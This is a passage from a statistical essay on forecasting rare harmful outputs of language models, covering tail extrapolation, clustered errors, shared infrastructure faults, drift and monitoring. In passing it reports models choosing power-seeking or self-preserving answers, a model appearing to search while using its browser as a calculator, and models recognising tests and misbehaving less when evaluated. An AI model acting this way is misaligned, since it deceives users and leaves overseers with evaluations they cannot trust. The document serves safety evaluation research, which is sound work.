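A higher score means a higher probability. The score is about −2.6 for p = 1 in a million, −1.9 for 1 in 1,000, 0.4 for 50% and 4.6 for 99%. It has no upper limit, so extrapolating it never gives a probability above 1.

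The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Measure the scores of m test prompts and rank them from highest to lowest.
2. Estimate how rare each of the ten highest scores is. The highest of 1,000 scores, for example, is roughly a one-in-1,000 score.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of this rarity against the score.
4. Extend the line to find the score that one prompt in n would exceed, and convert it back to a probability.

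Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the one-in-100 score is −2.6 and the one-in-1,000 score is −2.0, and the line passes through both. Each tenfold increase in rarity then adds 0.6 to the score.

| Exceeded by one prompt in | Score | −ln p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −2.6 | 13.5 | 0.00014% |
| 1,000 (measured) | −2.0 | 7.4 | 0.06% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.4 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
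| 100,000 (forecast) | −0.8 | 2.2 | 11% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −0.2 | 1.2 | 29% |

No prompt in the test came close to producing harm regularly, but the line implies that the riskiest of 100,000 prompts would produce it about one time in nine. From each row to the next, −ln p falls by a factor of 1.8, so it follows a power law in the number of prompts.

Jones and colleagues forecast three measures of risk from the line:

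- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts. For 100,000 prompts in the example, the forecast is 11%.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. For a threshold of 10%, it is about 1 in 90,000.
- **Aggregate risk** is the probability of at least one harmful output if the model replies once to each of n prompts. For 100,000 prompts, it is about 60%.

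Aggregate risk can be high even when every prompt is fairly safe. If each of 100,000 prompts had an elicitation probability of 1 in 50,000, the chance of at least one harmful output would be 86%. Jones and colleagues found cases like this in their data.

### Why the tail might be straight

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, justifies the line. Its central theorem is about the maximum of many independent draws from one distribution. If the distribution of this maximum settles into a stable shape after rescaling, that shape belongs to one of three families. The Fréchet family arises from power-law tails, the Weibull family from distributions with an upper limit, and the Gumbel family from many distributions in between, including the normal, lognormal and exponential.

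A Gumbel variable exceeds x with probability 1 − exp(−e^(−(x−μ)/β)), where μ sets its location and β its spread. For large x, this probability is close to e^(−(x−μ)/β), whose logarithm is linear in x. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores have this kind of tail.

A distribution in the Gumbel family may not give a straight line over the range of a forecast. The normal distribution belongs to the family, but the logarithm of its tail keeps bending downwards, so a line fitted to the ten highest scores would increasingly overestimate more extreme ones. Jones and colleagues also argue by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a model's loss tends to fall in a straight line as the logarithm of computing power rises. Searching more prompts for the riskiest one is a little like training for longer. The analogy makes a straight line plausible but doesn't prove it, so the main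 evidence for it is how well the forecasts perform.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 requests for dangerous information. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not been trained as assistants. In most experiments, they computed the probability of one particular harmful answer, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer would have required many samples per prompt. They then used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, extrapolating by up to almost three orders of magnitude.

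As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. They call this the lognormal method, because it makes −ln p lognormal.

| Measure | Average error of the straight-line method | Average error of the lognormal method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from tests of 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1.7 is a factor of 50 and an error of 2.4 is a factor of 250. The straight-line method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases and the lognormal method in 72%. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

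The straight-line method's forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% of forecasts must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

Larger tests improved the straight-line forecasts much more than the lognormal ones. For behaviour frequency, the lognormal method's error rose from 3.3 to 4.0 as the test grew from 100 to 1,000 prompts. Most of the additional prompts are ordinary, and fitting a normal curve more closely to them doesn't necessarily improve its fit to extreme prompts.

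Jones and colleagues ran a smaller experiment closer to real use, sampling at least 100 replies per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checking them for dangerous content. The average error in worst-query risk was 0.17 orders of magnitude. This isn't directly comparable with the 1.7 above because the probabilities were much larger, leaving less room for error on a logarithmic scale. In another experiment, they varied the instructions given to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and measured how often it chose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error in behaviour frequency was 1.05 orders of magnitude, compared with 4.1 for the lognormal method.

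A slope fitted to ten points has a standard error of about 45%, according to the formula behind Gabaix's corrected standard error for city sizes. In the worked example, the forecast for 100,000 prompts is 11%, but changing the slope by one standard error moves it to 4% or 43%, depending on the direction, even if the line still passes through the highest measured score. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are sensitive to which prompts are in the test, and suggest adding estimates of uncertainty.

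### What the forecasts assume

Apart from the straight tail, a forecast of this kind relies on three assumptions.

- **One distribution of prompts.** Test prompts and deployment prompts must come from the same distribution, because the line describes only the prompts that the test represents.
- **Independent draws.** The formula 1 − F^n multiplies the probabilities for separate prompts, which is valid only if one prompt carries no information about the next. Aggregate risk also requires the replies to be independent once the prompts are known.
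- **An unchanged model.** Each prompt must keep the elicitation probability it had in the test. A new model version, system prompt, sampling temperature or safety filter could change it.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge the first assumption, saying that they studied only an increase in the number of prompts, not a difference between test and deployment prompts. They hope that past prompts will represent future ones for many risks, and that developers can collect representative prompts from earlier use or a small beta test. But they note that a beta test does not solve the problem of changes over time, that attackers may adapt to a model, and that users may find new applications as models improve. They leave testing the forecasts under such changes to later work, and suggest updating the forecast with data collected during deployment as a partial remedy.

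The second and third assumptions get less attention, although shared shocks break the former and drifting rates the latter.

### Later tests of the straight-line forecast

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines where the straight-line forecast's errors come from and divides the error into three parts.

The first part is noise in the ranks. On average, one prompt in 1,001 scores above the highest of 1,000 test scores, but on a logarithmic scale the fraction is typically smaller. The usual method therefore treats the highest scores as more common than they are, which tends to make the forecast too high. This fits what Jones and colleagues found, which is that their method overestimated more often than it underestimated.

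The second part is curvature. If the tail is lighter than exponential, the line overshoots, and if it is heavier, the line falls short.

The third part arises when the test happens to contain no prompts of a rare but dangerous kind. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, such prompts made up 0.32% of the total. A test with 44 prompts would contain none of them 87% of the time, but a deployment with 891 would contain at least one 94% of the time. A line fitted to the test results then describes only the common prompts, not the dangerous ones. No forecasting method that uses only the common prompts can solve this if a model's behaviour on them says little about its behaviour on rare ones.

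Schwarzer and Niekum designed that experiment to make the forecast fail, but they also tested the method on 85,601 real prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations whose moderation data marked these prompts as toxic. They defined the risk as the probability that a response began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the typical shortfall ranged from a factor of 5 to 246, with no consistent trend by model size. These figures come from tests with only 44 prompts, and selecting the worst deployment size makes the method look worse than it usually would.

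The forecast can also be too high, as it was on average for response length and an automatic toxicity rating in tests with 5,000 WildChat prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest that these scores level off near an upper limit, while the line continues past it. For a score based on the probability of harmful tokens, the forecast was too low on average with 1,000 test prompts but too high with 25,000. A developer therefore can't correct the method by always adding the same safety margin.

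Schwarzer and Niekum's solution is to fine-tune the model until the line predicts its tail well. On the toxic WildChat prompts, a version of this training that barely changed the model reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2. They warn that a model trained against a risk score could improve the score without becoming safer, so developers should also check it with measurements not used in training.

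### Estimating rare events without extrapolating

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes forecasting, which extends a trend, from directly estimating the probability of a particular rare event. Importance sampling is one direct method. Another splits a rare event into several less rare steps, as Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) do in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. Suppose one prompt in ten produces a response of more than 1,000 tokens, one in ten of those produces more than 3,000, and one in ten of those more than 8,000. The probability of a response of more than 8,000 tokens is the product of the three shares, or 1 in 1,000. At each step, the program searches for new prompts near those that passed the previous threshold, so it doesn't have to find the rarest responses by chance.

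Eshra and colleagues used this method to estimate how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced extremely long responses. For the ten open models, they also measured extreme repetition. Some estimates needed as few as 200 prompts. But the method requires a precisely defined distribution of prompts, which they created by turning random numbers into sequences of tokens. The estimates varied substantially between versions of this distribution, so they treat each result as a property of the model and the prompt distribution together, not as an estimate of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

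### Forecasts from real conversations

OpenAI has tested forecasts against deployments, though only for more common behaviours. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations with an existing ChatGPT model, removed the last reply from each, and had a new model write a replacement. They used the share of undesired replies as the forecast for the new model, then measured the same behaviours in real use after its release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, and 20 kinds of undesired behaviour.

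According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, far less than the typical errors in the extrapolation experiments. But simulating deployment cannot measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, which are the ones extrapolation is meant to forecast.

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for a behaviour in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while appearing to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between their simulation and the real system. They estimate that, with a perfect simulation, changes in the conversations would have caused errors of at most about a factor of 2.5. Assuming a single prompt distribution was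 therefore a reasonable approximation for fairly common behaviours in successive versions of one product.

The assumption of constant rates did less well. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, although OpenAI also changed system prompts and other settings during those periods. The simulation was more accurate than simply assuming that the new model would behave like the old one for only 11 of the 20 behaviours, but for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Williams and colleagues caution that their forecasts depend on the traffic they sampled and do not show what would happen after a sudden change in what models can do.

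### Do incident counts inherit the tail?

The argument's fourth premise is that counts of harmful outputs follow the same pattern as random growth under shared conditions. Differences between prompts support part of this premise, because elicitation probabilities cover many orders of magnitude and a few prompts can account for most of the risk. In the worked example, about 1 prompt in 6,000 has an elicitation probability above 1%, but these prompts produce at least 60% of the expected harmful outputs. A test with 1,000 prompts would include none of them about 85% of the time.

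Because e^(−ψ) equals −ln p, a straight-line forecast in the score makes the share of prompts above p proportional to a power of −ln p, rather than to a power of p as in Zipf's law. The local tail exponent therefore rises with p. In the example, it is about 0.5 at p = 0.06%, close to the Zipf value of 1 at 1.7%, and 1.7 at 11%. Researchers who measured only a narrow range around 1.7% could mistake this curve for Zipf's law.

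The data also provide no evidence of growth, because Jones and colleagues kept the models fixed, as did *Estimating Tail Risks*. The spread they found therefore reflects lasting differences between prompts, although the data do not show how those differences arose.

A heavy tail across prompts does not necessarily make the daily number of incidents heavy-tailed or even overdispersed. Suppose a service answers a million independently chosen prompts a day, with elicitation probabilities distributed as in the example. Before its prompt is known, each reply has the same chance of being harmful, about 9 in a million. The daily count therefore follows a Poisson distribution with a mean and variance of about 9, as it would if every prompt were equally risky.

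The variance is higher if many people send the same prompt. If the million requests consist of 1,000 different prompts, each sent 1,000 times, the mean is still 9 but the variance is about 620. On most days none of the prompts is very risky, but one with an elicitation probability of 30% would add about 300 incidents. Differences between prompts can make incident counts more uneven when people copy prompts or when popular topics change together, but not when every request is an independent draw.

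## What shared shocks and drifting rates do to rare-event estimates

Incident counts can vary widely even if no two users send the same prompt, because a faulty server or a new model version can change the probability of harm for a whole day's requests. Calculations that treat the outputs as independent then underestimate how often incidents come in large clusters and overestimate how much a test without failures proves. Shared conditions are enough to cause both errors, whether or not anything in language models grows the way cities do.

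### Independent outputs and the rule of three

Suppose each of n outputs is harmful with a small probability p, independently of the others. The probability of at least one harmful output is then about 1 − e^(−np), where np is the expected number of harmful outputs. This probability is 63% when np is 1 and 95% when np is 3.

The rule of three follows from the same formula. The probability that a test of n outputs has no failures is about e^(−np), which is 5% when np is 3. If the true rate were above 3/n, a test would be clean less than 5% of the time, so testers can use 3/n as a 95% upper bound. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons with more than 30 cases. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without a certain complication can rule out only risks above about 3%. To show that a model gives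 a harmful reply less than once in ten million, testers would need 30 million clean replies.

The rule applies to independent trials, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback specify in their discussion of tests with no failures. If the trials are not independent, such a test can be much weaker evidence that failures are rare.

### A rate that changes from day to day

A service that produces ten million outputs a day, of which one in a million is harmful on average, produces an average of 10 harmful outputs a day. If the outputs are independent and the rate is constant, the daily number of harmful outputs follows a Poisson distribution with a standard deviation of 3.2.

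Now suppose each day has its own rate, drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of one in a million. Given a day's rate, that day's outputs are still independent. By the law of total variance, chance within days contributes 10 to the variance of the daily count. Differences between days contribute 100, because the standard deviation of an exponential distribution equals its mean. The total variance is 110, so the standard deviation is 10.5. The probability of at least k incidents in a day is now (10/11)^k.

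| | Constant rate | Exponentially distributed daily rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average incidents per day | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3.2 | 10.5 |
| Days with no incidents | 0.005% | 9% |
| Days with at least 20 | 0.3% | 15% |
| Days with at least 50 | about 2 in 10^19 | 0.9% |

A day with 50 incidents would practically never happen at a constant rate, but it happens about three times a year with the varying rate, even though the average is the same.

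For a fixed average rate, shared variation concentrates incidents on fewer days, which makes "at least one incident" less likely and large clusters much more likely. Ignoring this variation would therefore make forecasts of aggregate risk, such as those of Jones and colleagues, too high. It would also make a company that has to investigate every incident underestimate its busiest days, so that it plans for 20 incidents a day and sometimes gets 50.

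The intraclass correlation measures how much outputs from the same day resemble each other. It is the correlation between two such outputs, each counted as 1 if harmful and 0 if not, and it equals

ρ = Var(p)/[m(1 − m)],

where m is the mean rate. In this example ρ is about one in a million. Sharing a day multiplies the variance of a count of n outputs by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, which is 11 for ten million outputs. Ten million outputs therefore carry only as much information about the long-run rate as 900,000 independent ones. The crossover size is a million outputs a day. At a service with 10,000 a day, the same variation in rates would raise the variance by only 1%.

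Averaging over longer periods helps only if conditions change often. The service has 3,650 incidents a year on average. The standard deviation of the yearly total is 60 if the rate is constant, 200 if each day has a new rate, and about 610 if each rate lasts ten days.

### What a test without failures can support

If testers check n outputs on a single day, and daily rates follow an exponential distribution with mean m, the probability of a clean test is 1/(1 + nm). This probability falls to 5% when m is 19/n, so the 95% upper bound on the long-run rate is 19/n, more than six times the 3/n given by the rule of three.

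If they spread the same n outputs evenly over D independent days, the probability becomes 1/(1 + nm/D)^D, and the bound falls quickly.

| Days in the test | 95% upper bound on the long-run rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19/n |
| 2 | 6.9/n |
| 5 | 4.1/n |
| 10 | 3.5/n |
| 30 | 3.15/n |
| Any number, if the rate is constant | 3/n |

The service with a mean rate of one in a million would pass a one-day test of ten million outputs 9% of the time. If those outputs were spread evenly over ten days, it would pass about 0.1% of the time.

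A one-day test still gives a valid bound of 3/n for the rate on that day, but it doesn't bound the rate on other days. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, makes a similar distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on the questions in the test, and generalised accuracy, which is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. The two need different error bars, because only the error bar for generalised accuracy has to account for which questions happened to be in the test.

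The figure of 19/n also depends on the exponential distribution. The table shows other cases, in which the daily rate follows a gamma distribution.

| Standard deviation of the daily rate, as a share of its mean | Upper bound from a clean one-day test |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3/n |
| 50% | 4.5/n |
| 100% | 19/n |
| 141% | 200/n |

A clean one-day test can't show how much the rate varies between days, so testers have to choose the row on other grounds.

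In the worst case, most days are perfectly safe and a few are so bad that any test on them would fail. Testing more outputs per day then doesn't help, and something like the rule of three applies to days instead of outputs. After ten clean days, testers can rule out only a share of bad days above 26%. To rule out a share of 5%, they need 59 clean days.

### If the rates themselves are Zipf-like

The exponential distribution has a fairly light tail, since only about one day in 22,000 has a rate above ten times the mean. Suppose instead that the rate p varies across conditions, such as days, servers or topics, with a density proportional to p^(−2) between one in a billion and one in a thousand. The mean is then about 1.4 in 100 million, and each of the six tenfold ranges of p contributes a sixth of it.

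Suppose testers choose 100 conditions at random and measure each rate exactly. About one condition in 100 has a rate above one in ten million, so the highest rate they find will typically be near that level. But conditions above that level span four of the six ranges and account for two-thirds of the mean. The most likely sample average is therefore about 35% of the true mean, and half of all samples average less than 46% of it.

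Overestimates are rarer but larger. About one sample in 1,000 includes a condition with a rate above one in 10,000, which makes the sample average more than 70 times the true mean. Testers would need about 520,000 conditions to bring the standard error down to 10% of the mean, compared with 100 if the rates were exponentially distributed.

This case is hypothetical because neither Jones and colleagues nor *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* measured how rates vary between days or servers.

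### Shared shocks in deployed systems

In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure faults lowered the quality of answers from Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes in unusual detail how a shared fault spreads through a large service, though it concerns answer quality rather than harmful outputs.

The first fault sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for an upcoming version that could handle longer texts. It began on August 5 and initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among servers greatly increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. The share differed between the platforms that offer Claude.

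| Sonnet 4 requests | Share misrouted | Expected number in a test of 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Initially | 0.8% | 80 |
| In the worst hour | 16% | 1,600 |
| On Amazon Bedrock, at the peak | 0.18% | 18 |
| On Google's Vertex AI | under 0.0004% | under 0.04 |

A test of 10,000 requests on Vertex AI would have had less than a 4% chance of including a misrouted request. A tester could have concluded that the problem did not exist, even though it affected about one in six Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour.

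The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a wrong server had handled a user's request, it was likely to handle the follow-ups. Suppose 1% of requests go to the wrong server and every user sends 20. If the errors were independent, 18% of users would have at least one misrouted request, and most of those would have exactly one. If routing were completely sticky, 1% of users would have all 20 misrouted. The average number of misrouted requests is the same in both cases, but the variance of the total is 20 times as high with sticky routing. Anthropic's routing was somewhere in between, and about 30% of users of Claude Code, its programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

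The second fault, a configuration error on one type of chip, changed token probabilities directly. From August 25, it occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare in context, such as Thai characters in a reply to an English prompt. An estimate of those probabilities that was accurate on August 24 would have been far too low when the error occurred.

The third fault was in a compiler and could remove the most likely token from the model's choices. Whether it did depended on unrelated factors, such as which operations ran before or after, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The three faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports looked like random variation.

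A single change has also caused a burst of harmful outputs. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic content on the social network X. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the developers blamed an update that accidentally added outdated instructions and was live for 16 hours. A one-hour test at a random time that month would have had about a 2% chance of overlapping with those 16 hours.

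Other shared conditions last much longer but affect only part of the traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people generated 133 million exchanges there. We can't tell from the missing classifiers alone how many replies were harmful, but tests of the public service with its classifiers on could not have measured the risk on those platforms.

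### Clustered standard errors

Statisticians in other fields have long dealt with data from shared conditions. The simplest remedy is to correct the standard error, the typical size of the error due to sampling.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains the method for tests whose questions come in related groups, or clusters. The squared standard error becomes

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

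where SE₀ is the standard error for independent questions, sᵢ is the score on question i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers all ordered pairs of different questions in the same cluster. If scores within a cluster tend to be high or low together, the sum is positive and the standard error increases.

Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM includes each mathematics question in ten languages.

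| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Standard error assuming independence | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

The 9,622 questions in DROP gave only about as much statistical information as 1,000 independent ones. The MGSM figures imply an intraclass correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same question. Developers can now correct for such correlation with libraries such as *evalci* (2026), which is designed for comparing evaluation results.

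For incident counts, the clusters could be days, servers, users or model versions. But the method fails in two cases where testers of rare harms most need it. If a test has no failures, every score equals the average, so every term is zero and so is the standard error. If all the data come from one day, the positive and negative terms almost cancel, so the standard error is again close to zero, even though one day of data can't show how much days vary.

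The correction can be unreliable on small data sets even when they contain some failures. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent values approximately follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested error bars based on this theorem on simulated evaluations whose true success rates they knew. With 100 independent questions, 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. With small samples of clustered questions, neither the ordinary nor the clustered intervals contained the true rate as often as they should have.

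If a service produces billions of outputs over 20 days and each day has its own rate, there are still only 20 independent observations of the daily rate.

### Beta-binomial and hierarchical models

A beta-binomial model describes the variation between clusters by giving each cluster its own probability of failure, drawn from a beta distribution. Outputs within a cluster are independent given that probability. The service with exponentially distributed rates is nearly a special case. With data from many days, analysts can estimate the mean rate and the intraclass correlation.

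In the clustered simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian version of this model had the right coverage at every sample size. It had an advantage because they had generated the data from the same model. When they made the assumed success rates unrealistic, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than those based on the central limit theorem. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) fits a beta-binomial model to ten answers to each of 1,400 reasoning questions and checks the predictions on 1,387 others.

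Even a correct mean and intraclass correlation don't determine how bad the worst days are. A service whose rate is 0.9 in a million on 99% of days and 11 in a million on the rest has about the same mean and intraclass correlation as the exponential example, but its worst days are different.

| | Exponentially distributed rate | Rare shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Average incidents per day | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 10.5 | 10.5 |
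| Days with no incidents | 9% | 0.01% |
| Days with at least 100 | 0.007% | 0.8% |

The second service has more than 100 times as many days with at least 100 incidents. A few weeks of records would probably contain none of its bad days, and an analyst would then estimate an intraclass correlation near zero.

Hierarchical models allow for several levels of clustering at once, such as replies to the same prompt, prompts on the same topic and topics on the same platform. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework of this kind, developed at the UK AI Security Institute. The framework uses partial pooling, in which each group's estimate also draws on the results of similar groups. This is most useful for groups with few observations.

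Their first example also shows that an overall estimate depends on how different conditions are weighted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Pooling all the answers gives 78%, which is close to the reasoning score because most of the questions were reasoning questions. The hierarchical model's overall estimate was midway between the two domains. Neither weighting is necessarily right for deployment risk. If a tenth of real requests concern a dangerous topic, that topic should have a tenth of the weight, however many test prompts it has.

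*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with three other methods, including the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole clusters. In its test of AI agents, the hierarchical estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. The test measured fairly common successes, which provide much more information than rare failures.

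When a test finds few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior, the distribution analysts assume before seeing the data. Luettgau and colleagues rightly argue that stating a prior openly is an advantage because others can criticise it, but openness doesn't supply the missing data. In the clean one-day test example, plausible assumptions about daily variation moved the bound from 4.5/n to 200/n. An analyst should report that range as well as the preferred estimate.

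### The extremal index and doubts about independence

The extremal index, θ, measures how much rare events cluster in a long record. If the events come in separate clusters, the overall pattern stays the same, and distant parts of the record are nearly independent, θ is 1 divided by the average cluster size. If p is the long-run fraction of outputs that are harmful, the probability of no harmful output in n outputs is then about e^(−θnp), and a test that finds none gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/(θn). If harmful outputs come in runs of ten on average, θ is 0.1 and the bound is 30/n.

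The same correction applies to the maximum, because the highest of n dependent scores behaves roughly like the highest of θn independent ones. If users send groups of near-identical prompts, a forecast of the riskiest prompt's score among 100,000 should therefore use a number smaller than 100,000.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which this correction is easy to derive. In their model, a fraction x of tests fail in the long run, and the test after a failure also fails with probability λ. The probability of n clean tests is

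(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]^(n−1).

For small x this is close to e^(−(1−λ)nx), so 1 − λ acts as the extremal index. Tests are independent if λ equals x. If λ is 1, every test has the same result as the first, and a system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests.

The correction's main limit is that testers cannot estimate θ from a clean test, because it contains no clusters. The correction also fails if a shared condition lasts for the whole test. In the one-day example, the probability of a clean test is 1/(1 + nm), which falls much more slowly than an exponential as n grows, so no fixed θ can match it. Finally, θ corrects the chance of an event but does not describe how large the clusters can get.

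Salako and Zhao therefore ask how confident a sceptical assessor can be without knowing λ. They apply their method to a safety system at the British nuclear power station Sizewell B, where the target is a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000. If tests are independent, 99% confidence that the system meets the target requires about 46,000 tests without a failure. They then suppose that the assessor sees a 5% chance that tests are positively correlated, and calculate the lowest confidence compatible with the assessor's other beliefs.

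Confidence at first rises almost as fast as under independence, but then peaks and falls towards zero as clean tests accumulate. A very long clean run is unlikely if the tests are independent and the failure rate is nonzero, but unsurprising if the tests are perfectly correlated.

This is a worst-case result because it assumes that only systems that miss the target have positively correlated tests, although safe systems could have them too. Salako and Zhao also report preliminary results suggesting that confidence is much less sensitive to correlation if the assessor allows for the possibility that the software has no faults. That possibility is less plausible for a language model, which usually gives every possible reply some probability. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) concludes that the effect of doubting independence ranges from negligible to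 too large to ignore.

It also finds that a record with no failures can justify less confidence than one with some failures. In Salako and Zhao's model, a failure followed by a success at least proves that the tests are not perfectly correlated.

### Sampling across conditions

Changing how testers collect the data is often more useful than changing how they analyse it. Suppose they take k outputs on each of D independent days from the service with exponentially distributed rates. The squared standard error, as a share of the squared mean rate m, is

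(1/D) × [1 + 1/(km)].

With ten million outputs a day, km is 10 and the result is 1.1/D. With one million a day, the result is 2/D. Sampling one million a day for twice as many days therefore gives slightly better precision with a fifth of the total outputs.

The same reasoning applies to other conditions, so testers should cover different servers, platforms, languages, user groups and times of day. They also have to send requests through the same routes as real users' requests, because testing the model directly would miss a routing fault or an inactive filter.

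The days must differ in the condition that affects the rate. Ten consecutive days with the same model version provide ten observations of traffic and server load but only one of the version. If the version determines the rate, the bound from a clean test returns to 19/n under the assumptions of the example. Testers also can't plan to cover conditions they don't know about. Before August 2025, a tester would have had little reason to sample Sonnet 4 requests by the type of server that handled them.

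### Drifting rates

All these methods assume that the conditions in the data are representative of future conditions. If the rate drifts, widening the error bar does not fix the problem.

Suppose the service starts the year with a rate of one in a million, and the rate rises by 5% every week. By the end of the year it is 12.6 times as high. The year's records contain about 16,000 incidents and give an average rate of 4.5 in a million, with a standard error of less than 1% of that average if the outputs are otherwise independent. If the trend continues, next year's average will be 57 in a million, far outside even an error bar ten times as wide.

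Model updates are one cause of drift. A harmless example is the spread of "goblin" through successive versions of ChatGPT, where one version's records would not have predicted how often the next version used the word. Changes around the model can have similar effects. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made Claude worse at coding in March and April 2026.

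| Change | Introduced | Fixed or reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | March 4 | April 7 |
| A bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning in resumed sessions | March 26 | April 10 |
| An instruction to write shorter replies | April 16 | April 20 |

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks without finding a problem, but it later lowered performance by 3% on one evaluation in a broader set. These were quality faults too, but a harmful behaviour could change in the same way without a change in the model's name or version.

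Changes in users are harder to control. Suppose an attack succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and makes up one request in a million. It adds one harmful output per billion requests. If the attack becomes popular and its share rises to one request in 1,000, it adds one per million, which doubles the total rate in the example. Repeating the original safety test would not reveal the increase, because the model's response to every prompt is unchanged.

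If a model recognises tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour can be lower than its rate in deployment. Suppose it recognises 90% of test prompts and never misbehaves on them, but behaves on the others as it would with real users. The measured rate is then a tenth of the real one, and the upper bound on the real rate from n clean outputs should be 30/n instead of 3/n. If it recognises every test prompt, clean tests put no limit on the real rate. If later versions recognise more tests, the measured rate can also fall from version to version even if behaviour in deployment does not improve. Collecting more test outputs does not correct this bias. Testers need prompts and test environments that the model cannot distinguish from real use, or measurements from deployment.

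When a rate drifts at random, old data eventually do more harm than good. Suppose the logarithm of the rate takes an independent random step each day, with a standard deviation of 10% over a week. If analysts estimate the current rate from the last W days, the squared relative error is roughly

v/W + s²W/3,

where v is the squared relative error from a single day's count and s² is the variance of one day's step. The first term shrinks as the window gets longer, and the second grows because the data get older.

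With ten incidents a day and no variation other than drift, the best window is about two weeks, and the typical error is 12%. If the daily rate also varies exponentially around its drifting mean, the best window is about seven weeks and the typical error is 21%. Years of additional records would not reduce either error. Analysts can allow for drift by making forecasts less certain the further ahead they look. But they must estimate the speed of the drift from past data, and a sudden update may not resemble any earlier change.

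### Continued monitoring

Because the rate can change after any test, developers need to keep measuring it. Shared shocks make this harder by increasing the normal variation. Suppose the service's developers want at most one false alarm a year. They can set the alarm at 21 incidents a day if the rate is constant, but they have to set it at 62 if rates are exponentially distributed, and a lasting doubling of the mean rate could then go unnoticed for weeks. Anthropic had this difficulty in 2025 and 2026, when it could not at first distinguish users' complaints from the normal variation in feedback.

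Comparing two versions on the same day removes some of this variation. If a developer randomly assigns users to the old or the new version, a shock that raises both incident counts will change their ratio much less than it changes either count. The comparison does not remove shocks that affect only one version, and it needs enough incidents to be informative.

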